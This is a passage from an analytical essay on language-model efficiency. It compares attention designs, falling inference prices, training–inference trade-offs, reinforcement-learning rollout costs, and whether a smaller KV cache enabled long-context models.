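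Liu and colleagues' larger experiment, described earlier, gives a better estimate for multi-query attention. Perplexity with multi-query attention was 1.0% higher than with full attention on text like the training data and 3.2% higher on average. The conversion that gave latent attention a gain of 14% (with 1.0 of the loss removable) turns these figures into compute-equivalent gains of about 0.92 and 0.78.

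Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains from published results, but they treated speed inconsistently. They gave FlashAttention a gain of 1, because it changes neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training steps, and listed its two- to fourfold speedup separately. For sparse attention, though, they based their estimate of 4.8 to 7 on speedups. The 7 is roughly the average of a 9-fold faster forward pass and a 6-fold faster backward pass in DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention. The 4.8 comes from comparing a sparse model that took 0.55 units of time per step with a dense model that had twice as many parameters and took 1.33. They doubled the ratio of these times to account for the extra parameters, but the time per step should already reflect the model's size, in which case the ratio is 2.4. If they had also counted FlashAttention's speedup as a gain, it would have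 scored 2 to 4.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the same project by one of its members, concludes that AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find the best ideas during a takeoff if the benefits of those ideas show up only in large training runs. That may hold for the transformer, but multi-query attention is a poor example. Its main benefit is faster decoding, which Shazeer measured on a small translation model, and the formula for the size of the KV cache gives the memory saving for a model of any size. Josephson also reports Davidson's more general reply that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

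### Falling prices, and how much of the fall is distillation

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the price of a given score fell on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (very difficult science questions), a benchmark that imitates the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs). They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on each benchmark, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

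To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, they repeated the estimate for models with public weights. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then removed the part of the estimate that came from cheaper hardware.

| Benchmark | Price decline per year, all models | Public weights only | Public weights, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
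| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | no data | no data |

The threefold figure comes from the last column, whose 90% intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. The estimates also depend heavily on which models are included. With all public-weight models instead of only the best ones, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA-Diamond is 0.85, which would mean no progress. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

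"Algorithmic" here means whatever remains after accounting for hardware and margins. It includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In the earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress at 3- to 10-fold a year and divided its causes into two groups. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs reduce the number of active parameters needed to reach a given score, while KV caching and grouped-query attention reduce the cost of running each active parameter. They found only a small decline in cost per parameter among the best models, and input token prices falling almost twice as fast as output token prices. A smaller cache helps decoding most, so if it had been the main cause of the price declines, output prices should have fallen at least as quickly as input prices. This evidence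 is weak because prices also reflect commercial choices.

Byrnes accepts the threefold figure but thinks distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and reach scores that used to need a larger model. A commenter replied that distillation is a one-time gain, because once every company distils, the gap between small and large models should stay constant. Byrnes answered with an example in which one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, another distils the much better Claude Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion, and the two small models score the same. The price of that score has fallen although the method of distillation has not changed. The commenter agreed that this could happen, but wondered whether some of the drop should still count as algorithmic.

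The example explains how distillation could cause a steady decline, but nobody in the exchange measured how much of the decline it caused. *The Price of Progress* suggests distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons for the faster decline at high scores. The best estimate of progress in inference efficiency therefore gives almost no indication of how much of that progress came from faster attention.

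The benchmarks may also understate the contribution. GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics problems have short prompts, although reasoning models may write long answers to them. Repairing software takes much more context, and cached tokens make up a significant part of its cost. But SWE-bench Verified has too few public-weight models for algorithmic progress to be estimated, so the threefold figure leaves out the task on which KV-cache savings probably matter most.

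While the price of a fixed score was falling, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues therefore also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant spending. Among models on the price-performance frontier, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA-Diamond grew about 3.7-fold a year in the raw data and about twofold at constant spending. The constant-spending estimate is perhaps the nearest published approximation to growth in cognitive output, although the same money also buys better hardware each year.

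### How the four methods score

The table below combines the results from this section and the previous three. The entries in the last column are inferred from the other evidence, and nobody has measured them.

| Method | Training compute at a fixed loss | Running cost at a fixed score | Cognitive output of fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | No gain (1.0×) | Cheaper prefill, almost no change in decode | Higher for work that involves reading long texts |
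| Multi-query attention | Small loss (roughly 0.8–0.9×) | Much cheaper: 12× faster decoding in Shazeer's model | Much higher for long answers, minus a small loss in quality |
| Latent attention | Small gain (roughly 1.05–1.25×) | Much cheaper: a cache 28–57× smaller than with full attention | Much higher on chips with fast arithmetic |
| Sparse attention | No gain by 6·N·D; 1.5× on texts of 64,000 tokens if attention operations count | Attention up to 7.6× faster in decode and 14.2× in prefill at a million tokens | Much higher for very long tasks, if quality holds up |

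Latent attention is the only one of the four attention innovations that clearly counts as progress when measured by training compute, and its gain is modest. Multi-query attention counts as a step backwards, so by this measure Google's algorithms got slightly worse when it adopted the method for PaLM. All four count as progress when measured by running cost, and multi-query attention is then among the largest advances of its period.

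The running-cost figures somewhat overstate the savings because they mostly describe the attention step or the cache. A complete service speeds up by less, as Meng and Pan found with DeepSeek-V3.1. Multi-query attention also loses some quality, so a developer who adopts it needs a slightly larger or longer-trained model to get back to the old score, which uses up some of the saving.

Even within one measure, the result can depend on the unit. If training efficiency is measured in chip-hours instead of operations, FlashAttention goes from no gain to a gain of 1.3–1.5× in Sanderson and colleagues' runs. Amodei, as quoted by Byrnes, uses a third unit, money. His "compute multiplier" is the factor by which an idea cuts the cost of training a model to a given score on, for instance, a coding task, and it explicitly includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. FlashAttention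 therefore counts in full. Multi-query attention still counts for little, except where training involves a lot of decoding, as reinforcement learning does.

Many disagreements about whether faster attention is "real" algorithmic progress are therefore about what to hold fixed, and more experiments would not resolve them. In a note to the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho likewise separates inference efficiency from the training estimates.

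### Byrnes's categories and the objections to them

Byrnes avoids a single total and sorts progress into five categories, with a rough estimate for each where one seems possible.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimisers, mixture of experts | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and its tuning |
| Long context windows | Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention | Probably very important, no number |
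| Optimisations for a particular set-up | FlashAttention, low precision | Large on a fixed set-up, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Main cause of falling running costs |
| Changes that aren't really efficiency | Reasoning, learning from human feedback, images | None |

A factor of 10 since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below the usual estimates. None of the attention methods is in the core category. Byrnes does not classify sparse attention, but it would presumably belong in the long-context group.

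As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes's tentative breakdown is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core algorithm, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from better data, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses, and other combinations would fit the total equally well. Still, the example shows that a halving time close to Ho's can arise with only a modest contribution from the learning algorithm.

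Byrnes asked readers for corrections, and commenters supplied many. One listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gave a gain of about 2×. Byrnes raised the estimate for the core category from 3–5× to 10×. Another commenter argued that small experiments could badly underestimate this category, since some methods help only in large models. Byrnes agreed that minor inaccuracies were likely, but the commenter thought the errors could be large.

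The same list of objections compared three model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute to reach a given score as two public families from 2023. The commenter saw this as evidence of a large algorithmic advantage. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, and that either the algorithms or the data could explain the difference.

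Other objections were about where to draw the lines between categories. One commenter wanted to count reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback as efficiency, because they let a small model match a larger one trained without them. Byrnes replied that Ho and colleagues had measured perplexity, so these methods could not explain their trend. Both positions are correct, because the commenter was holding a benchmark score fixed and Byrnes was holding loss fixed. Someone else objected to separating data from algorithms, since an algorithm selected the educational web pages in nanochat's training data.

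The border between long context and optimisations is also doubtful, because some attention methods serve both purposes. FlashAttention is an optimisation in Byrnes's scheme, but it also made training on long texts practical. Multi-query and latent attention are in the long-context group, but they also make short conversations cheaper when a server handles many at once.

The long-context category is also the only one without a number. Byrnes is sceptical that Amodei credits it with a factor of more than 100, which would help explain a guess as high as fourfold a year, but can't rule it out. Ho and colleagues estimate that longer contexts reduced the loss by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did, but this covers only the effect on average perplexity and leaves out any task that a model with a short context could not attempt.

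## Converting cheaper inference into equivalent training compute

A takeoff model that includes only one kind of software progress can count cheaper inference only by converting it into training compute. There are three ways to do this, each assuming a different use for the savings. An operator can let the model do more work on each task, which partly makes up for less training. A developer can spend the money saved on a larger training run. Where training includes generating text, cheaper generation also lowers the cost of training directly. The three results can't be added together, because a company can use the same saving only once. Eth and Davidson make a similar point about training efficiency, which a developer can turn into a faster model or a more capable one, but not both in full.

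### More work per task in place of more training

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far developers can cut one kind of compute by spending more of the other, with no change in performance. They measured this training–inference trade-off in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. If β OOMs of training compute can replace α OOMs of inference compute, an innovation that makes inference g times cheaper is worth

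g^(β/α)

times as much training compute. The innovation saves log₁₀ g OOMs of inference, and each of those corresponds to β/α OOMs of training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, from which the last two columns follow.

| Technique | Training (β) | Inference (α) | β/α | Value of a tenfold inference gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs | 1.71 | Out of range (a fivefold gain: 16×) |
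| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 10× |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | 10× |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 4.9× |

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than would minimize the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Pruning removes parameters from a trained model, and tree search examines possible moves before choosing one. In repeated sampling, the model attempts a task many times and a checker picks the best answer.

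Suppose a smaller KV cache makes decoding ten times cheaper, and the operator uses the saving to attempt each task ten times as often. If answers are expensive to check, performance improves as much as it would with 10^(1/1.45), or about 5, times the training compute. If the cache instead makes decoding five times cheaper, a developer without it could get the same saving by overtraining a smaller model, which would take 5^(1.2/0.7), or about 16, times the training compute.

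These figures differ partly because the sampling figure measures what the gain can be used to achieve, while the overtraining figure measures the training compute needed to get the same saving another way. A developer would use 16 times as much training compute only if it expected to run the model an enormous amount, so the overtraining figure is closer to an upper limit on what the gain is worth.

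The gains from each technique are also limited for its own reason. With repeated sampling, a model that solves a task with probability p succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 10% to 65%, but ten more raise it only to 88%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Somebody must also recognise the correct answer, which is why the trade-off covers six OOMs of inference where a computer can check answers and only about one and a half where it can't.

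Overtraining has a sharper limit. With the exponents that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the reducible part of the loss for N parameters and D training tokens is A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28. Shrinking the model raises the first term, so the developer has to train on more tokens to compensate by lowering the second. The table applies these exponents, starting from the model size that needs the least training compute.

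| Model is smaller, and cheaper to run, by | Text needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.06× |
| 2.2× | 2.8× | 1.3× |
| 3× | 5.3× | 1.8× |
| 5× | 26× | 5.3× |
| 8× | about 800× | about 100× |
| More than 10.4× | No amount is enough | – |

The first step takes almost no extra training compute, because training compute changes little near its minimum. The later steps take far more. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that corresponds to the second row. A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%.

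A constant exponent therefore gives the wrong conversion rate. At 1.71, a 2.2-fold inference gain would be worth 3.9 times the training compute, but this developer could get the same saving with 1.3 times. The fivefold gain would be worth 16 times the training compute at the constant exponent, but this developer would need only 5.3 times. The exponents in the scaling law are uncertain too. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and by their fit to all of these runs, a fivefold saving takes only 2.4 times the training compute. They found no point at which extra text stopped helping, although none of their curves fitted the smallest models well.

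The techniques also interact. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) optimizes model size, training text and number of attempts together. It fixes the compute for each answered token at C. Each attempt by a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so the number of attempts is C/(2N), and halving the model doubles the attempts. In experiments with 106 models, the best plan was to train a much smaller model than the usual rule recommends, on far more text, and sample it many times. A developer who already plans this way has used up part of both trade-offs, so exponents estimated for one technique at a time would misstate the value of further gains. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the exact optimum may not carry over to large models.

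### What reasoning models add

Reasoning models spend extra inference compute on longer chains of thought. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. With the corrected figure, a tenfold inference gain is equivalent to 7.3 times the training compute, instead of 5.2 times.

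The correction matters less than the uncertainty in the data. Each group spans half an OOM, so the typical training compute of the two groups could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. At those extremes, the tenfold gain would be equivalent to 2.7 or 20 times as much training compute. The training compute figures for most closed models are also outside estimates.

Counting tokens also ignores that a model trained with less compute usually needs less compute per token. In the post's comparison of two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and activates 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion. If the two groups differed in the same proportion, the models trained with less compute would need only about ten times as much inference compute, and a tenfold gain would be equivalent to about ten times the training compute.

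The rate also depends on the task. For the same proportional increase in tokens, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much as gpt-oss-20b on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a customer support test. Ruiloba Portilla also found that in every release period, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. That number generally rose over time, so the range of the trade-off is probably widening.

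*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) counts each OOM of inference as 0.7 OOMs of pre-training as a rule of thumb, so a tenfold gain is equivalent to 5 times the training compute. This agrees with the figure for repeated sampling, but it isn't independent evidence because the rule draws on Villalobos and Atkinson. The essay gives a range of 0.5 to 1 OOM, or 3 to 10 times the training compute, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

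Inference compute converts to reinforcement-learning compute at a different rate than to pre-training compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model. Raising the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took 100 times as much inference compute. Judging by the slope of the other chart, the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. At that rate, a threefold inference gain is equivalent to about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute. The effect on total training compute depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer already does. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, or by 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute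 as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution. The original charts had no numbers on their compute axes, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. A similar improvement in large models would make the two kinds of compute trade about one for one.

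### Spending the savings on a larger training run

The amount that cheaper inference can add to a training budget depends on how much the company was spending on inference. The training–inference trade-off gives a prediction, which Erdil derived for Epoch AI. Suppose a company spends T on training and I on inference. It can multiply T by 10^(βx) and divide I by 10^(αx) without changing performance, so its total compute is

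T · 10^(βx) + I · 10^(−αx)

If the company's split minimizes total compute, a tiny change in x leaves the total unchanged, which requires βT = αI. Training then takes α/(α+β) of all compute and inference takes β/(α+β). When one OOM of training replaces one OOM of inference, the best split is equal. For example, a company that spent 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could use 10 on each instead, cutting its total from 101 to 20.

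Villalobos and Atkinson's figures imply that training should take 37% of compute if overtraining sets the exchange rate between training and inference compute, and 59% if repeated sampling with expensive checking does. Epoch AI's rough count was consistent with an even split. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Each training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token, so training a model on around 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as running it on 30 trillion. More recently, Ord wrote that leading developers already spend more on deploying their models than on training them.

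If training has a share t of the budget, inference becomes g times cheaper, use grows by a factor u, and all the money saved goes to training, the training budget grows by a factor of

(1 − (1 − t) · u/g) / t

If compute is split evenly between training and inference, and use doesn't grow, a tenfold gain in inference efficiency multiplies the compute available for training by (1 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 1.9. The table gives the result of a tenfold gain in other cases.

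| Training's share of spending | Use stays the same | Use triples | Use grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.0× |
| 50% | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.0× |
| 37% | 2.5× | 2.2× | 1.0× |
| 20% | 4.6× | 3.8× | 1.0× |

Even free inference can multiply the training budget by only 1/t, where t is the share of compute spent on training. If compute is split evenly between training and inference, that limit is 2. A tenfold fall in inference cost would then multiply the training budget by 1.9, and a second tenfold fall would raise this to 1.99, about 5% more. The limit matters for long-run forecasts because inference is getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and lists a smaller KV cache among several causes. If inference use stayed constant, almost all of the possible savings would be reached within about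 two years.

Inference use has not stayed constant. Ord estimates that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. If a company's tokens became ten times cheaper while each answer became 30 times longer, it would spend three times as much on inference and have no savings to put into training.

Growth in use might be the better choice anyway. In an essay on AI's increasing returns to scale, Epoch AI models the output of a company's AI systems as proportional to I · T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the number of OOMs of inference that one OOM of training replaces. The essay suggests that c is around 1. Making inference g times cheaper multiplies output by g for any split of compute between training and inference, so the best split doesn't change. A company maximizing its output would therefore keep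 its training budget the same and run its models g times as much.

Two smaller effects reduce the 1.9 figure. Training with 1.9 times the compute usually means a larger model, which costs about 1.4 times as much to run, lowering the figure to about 1.86. Forethought also points out that large training runs work best in a single data centre, while companies can spread inference across many locations, so the freed chips may be in the wrong place for training.

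### Generating text during training

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored answers. After each update the model has to write new ones, because the old answers came from an earlier version of itself. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, describe the most that faster generation can do for this loop. If generation takes a share s of the time and becomes g times faster, the whole loop speeds up by

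1 / (1 − s + s/g)

They tested this with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and the large model checks them, leaving the distribution of answers unchanged. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, generation took 66% of the time and became 1.77 times faster. The formula predicts an overall speedup of 1.40, and they measured 1.41. In another experiment, generation took 72% of the time and became 1.54 times faster. The formula predicts 1.34, and they measured 1.35. The formula doesn't depend on what causes the speedup, so it also applies to speedups from a smaller KV cache.

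Measurements of s from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, mostly with the length of the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% of computing resources, also for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured 49% with the shorter answers typical of an ordinary service and 58% with longer chains of thought.

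When developers generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs, the split of GPUs shows generation's share of compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating for each GPU training, a share of 80–84%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that operates computers, reports splitting 64 eight-GPU machines evenly between the two tasks. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that generating about twice as fast made the whole process 1.7 times as fast, which implies a share of 82%.

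The share also changes when either stage gets faster. In the tests reported in *AREAL-DTA* (2026), a system that speeds up the training stage worked best with five GPUs generating and three training, compared with two generating and six training for the system it improved on. A faster decoder reduces generation's share, so each further decoder speedup is worth less.

| Share of generation (s) | Generation 2× faster | 5× faster | 10× faster | Limit |
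|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.7× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 70% | 1.5× | 2.3× | 2.7× | 3.3× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 2.8× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 3.6× | 5.3× | 10× |

These speedups apply only to reinforcement learning, so their value depends on its share of all training. The Beam model's pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 GPU-days. Its main reinforcement-learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or about 294,000 GPU-days. If those GPU counts held throughout, generation took 55–58% of the combined GPU time, and generating text five times faster would have cut the total by a factor of about 1.8. For the first reasoning models, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, so even eliminating generation compute would have saved less than 1% of the total.

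This is the only one of the three conversions that gives an actual reduction in the resources used for training, rather than an equivalent one. But the reduction shows up only in chip-hours or money, because methods such as multi-query attention remove almost no arithmetic from generation.

Several things can keep a faster decoder from reaching the limit in the table:

- Some of the generation time is idle time. In many systems, training waits for the longest answer, and *History Rhymes* reports that the first GPU to finish could sit idle for about 76% of the generation phase. A smaller cache that lets each GPU handle more answers at once raises total output but doesn't make the longest answer finish sooner.
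- Agents that use tools spend time waiting for those tools and re-reading their growing context, as Gholipour and colleagues note, and faster decoding shortens neither.
- Overlapping the stages already hides much of the cost. When Iso and colleagues ran generation and training at the same time, on 12 and 4 machines, their speedup fell from 1.35 to 1.24.
- If an operator compresses the cache only during generation, the training software computes slightly different probabilities for the same text, which distorts the learning signal. A design that the model uses in both stages, such as latent attention, avoids this.

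Faster generation also helps little if the model learns less from each answer. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making this stage more efficient and found reported gains in both speed and learning for only 12.

### From a smaller cache to a cheaper token

In all three formulas, g is the factor by which cost falls, while papers on the KV cache usually report a reduction in bytes. Using fewer bytes lowers the cost only where memory bandwidth or capacity limits decoding. *SortedRL* identifies bandwidth as the main limit on generation in reinforcement learning, but with short texts and large batches, a cache ten times smaller leaves g close to 1.

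In the 80-layer example from earlier sections, replacing grouped-query attention with latent attention makes the cache 3.6 times smaller, and the time to read 10,000 tokens of it falls from 2.7 to 0.8 milliseconds. But the arithmetic for each new token takes 0.9 milliseconds instead of 0.6. If the chip reads first and calculates afterwards, the total falls from 3.3 to 1.7 milliseconds, so g is about 2. If reading and calculation overlap completely, g is 3.

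The choice of g matters a lot in Meng and Pan's conversion of DeepSeek-V3.1, where a 7.8-fold kernel speedup raised the whole service's output by only 22–35%.

| Use of the saving | Value using the kernel's speedup | Value using the service's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts per task (exponent 0.69) | 4.1× | 1.15–1.23× |
| Larger training run (training is half of spending) | 1.9× | 1.18–1.26× |
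| Reinforcement learning with 80% generation | 3.3× | 1.17–1.26× |

All three conversions give about 1.2 for the service's speedup, and they differ a lot only when g is large. For many published attention methods, measuring g on a complete system would therefore reduce error more than settling which conversion to use.

### Why Z² does not apply

Under Eth and Davidson's rule, making a model Z times smaller cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of Z and the compute needed to train it by a factor of Z². The rule follows from the formula for training compute, 6·N·D, because a method that halves the number of parameters N also halves the number of training tokens D in the training plan that uses the least compute. This might suggest squaring an inference gain to convert it into an equivalent training gain.

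Changes to the KV cache don't change the number of parameters N or training tokens D. If we squared Shazeer's twelvefold gain in decoding speed, we would credit multi-query attention with a 144-fold gain in training efficiency, even though it slightly raised the loss.

A smaller model isn't proof that training has become more efficient. A developer with no better method can overtrain a model, using extra text to make up for having fewer parameters. The resulting model takes Z times less compute to run but more compute to train.

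## Whether a cheaper KV cache made long context and long reasoning possible

The conversions in the previous section treat a cheaper KV cache as a saving on work that a model could do anyway. A stronger claim is that the smaller cache gave models abilities they would otherwise lack, such as reading an entire code repository or reasoning for 100,000 tokens. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes writes that beyond a fairly short context, the memory demands of the original transformer would have pushed FLOP utilisation to almost zero, until multi-query attention made longer contexts practical. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

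1. Long contexts and long chains of reasoning need a large KV cache.
2. The size of the cache was the limit that kept contexts and reasoning short.
3. New attention designs shrank the cache enough to remove that limit.
4. Developers could not have bought the same abilities with more hardware.

If all four are true, the new designs made the abilities possible. If developers could have achieved the same abilities by using more hardware but would rarely have done so, the designs made them affordable. If other limits mattered more than the cache, the designs may only have made the abilities somewhat cheaper.

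### A million tokens on one kind of chip

Long contexts need a large cache. The table below is for the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter example from earlier sections, running on NVIDIA A100s with 80 GB of memory and 2 TB per second of bandwidth each. With eight key-value heads, the example has the same attention dimensions as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as listed in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The parameters take up 140 GB, so a server with eight A100s has 500 GB left for caches.

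The last two columns estimate the cost of one agent session whose context grows steadily to a million tokens. The model writes 200,000 of those tokens, and its tools supply the rest.

| Design | Cache at 1 million tokens | A100s needed for one user | Users on eight A100s | GPU-hours per session | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2,621 GB | 35 | 0 | 38 | $76 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 328 GB | 6 | 1 | 6 | $12 |
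| Latent | 92 GB | 3 | 5 | 3 | $6 |

The GPU-hours are calculated as if the chips read the cache at full bandwidth, do arithmetic at 70% of their advertised speed, and overlap the two during decoding. Real sessions would cost more. The price is $2 per GPU-hour, about what MiniMax's rental figures in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) imply for the newer H800.

With full attention, a single user occupies 35 GPUs, so no company could serve millions of customers this way. But Pope and colleagues had already split PaLM across 64 chips in 2022, and a $76 session would be worth the price for some legal or engineering work.

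Latent attention makes the cache 3.6 times smaller than grouped-query attention does, but the session still takes about half as many GPU-hours. In every row, about 1.5 GPU-hours go to the computation needed to read the tools' output, and sharing or compressing keys and values doesn't reduce that.

### Other limits on context length

Pre-training has no KV cache, so the size of the cache can't have kept developers from training on long texts. The memory problem in training was the table of attention scores, which would take up 2 TB per head for a million-token text. FlashAttention avoids storing this table. Multi-query attention helps only with decoding, though Byrnes credits it with making long contexts possible.

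A million-token text still produces more intermediate data during training than one chip can hold. *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention* (Liu, Yan et al., 2024) handles this by spreading attention over many devices. Each device holds one stretch of the text, and the devices pass blocks of keys and values around a ring until each has compared its queries with every key. This computes attention exactly, and developers can lengthen the context by adding devices.

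Liu, Yan and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, which uses full attention and has a 4,000-token context, and trained it on books in five stages, raising the context from 32,000 tokens to a million. By the cache formula, the finished model needs about 524 GB of cache to serve a single million-token text. It could find a single fact almost anywhere in such a text, but its score on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, fell from 39% to 35%. They published this in February 2024, a few months before DeepSeek introduced latent attention, so latent attention can't have been necessary for a million-token context. The model is small, though, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to models with more than 100 billion parameters.

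They later added newer models to one of their tests, which asks a model to retrieve two particular facts out of four hidden in a long text:

| Model | Attention | Score at 128,000 tokens | Score at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Llama 2 7B | Full | 83% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grouped-query | 87% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grouped-query | 90% | 0% |

The two newer models have much smaller caches and do slightly better at 128,000 tokens, but they fail at a million, most likely because their developers never trained them on texts that long. A smaller cache lets an operator give a model more text, but the model also has to be trained to use it.

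A model trained on 4,000 tokens has to learn, among other things, to handle position in longer texts, because its training did not include the RoPE angles that separate more distant tokens. A method called YaRN adjusts RoPE's rotations so that the short-context model is a good starting point for training on longer texts. A commenter on Byrnes's post notes that DeepSeek used it to extend V3's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 fine-tuning steps. V3 had latent attention from the beginning and still needed this step. Liu, Yan and colleagues used a simpler method, increasing one constant in RoPE in proportion to the context length.

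Developers also need long training texts, which are scarce. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax got them by joining code files, collecting long PDF documents and packing texts on related subjects together. It then lengthened the context in stages from 8,000 tokens to 192,000. When MiniMax lengthened the texts too quickly for M1, an earlier model, the gradients sometimes exploded during training, so it went from 32,000 tokens to a million in four stages.

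### When long context and long reasoning appeared

| Date | Event | Attention design |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shazeer publishes multi-query attention | Multi-query |
| 2022 | Google's PaLM, which Pope and colleagues tested on sequences of about 2,000 tokens | Multi-query |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 with 128,000 tokens | Unpublished |
| February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5 with 1 million tokens | Unpublished |
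| February 2024 | Extended Llama 2 7B with 1 million tokens | Full |
| March 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 200,000 tokens | Unpublished |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | Latent |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model | Unpublished |
| October 2025 | MiniMax-M2, a reasoning model with 192,000 tokens | Grouped-query |

The timing of longer contexts suggests that the KV cache was one of several limits on context length. Contexts stayed short for four years after multi-query attention shrank the cache in 2019, even at Google, which had adopted the method. They grew quickly only after FlashAttention, distributed attention, and better ways to extend position encodings arrived in 2022 and 2023.

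The commercial products are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well have used multi-query or grouped-query attention in their long-context models, which would fit the claim that long context required a smaller cache, but nobody outside the companies knows. Only the extended Llama 2 model clearly counts against that claim.

### Whether more hardware could have bought long context

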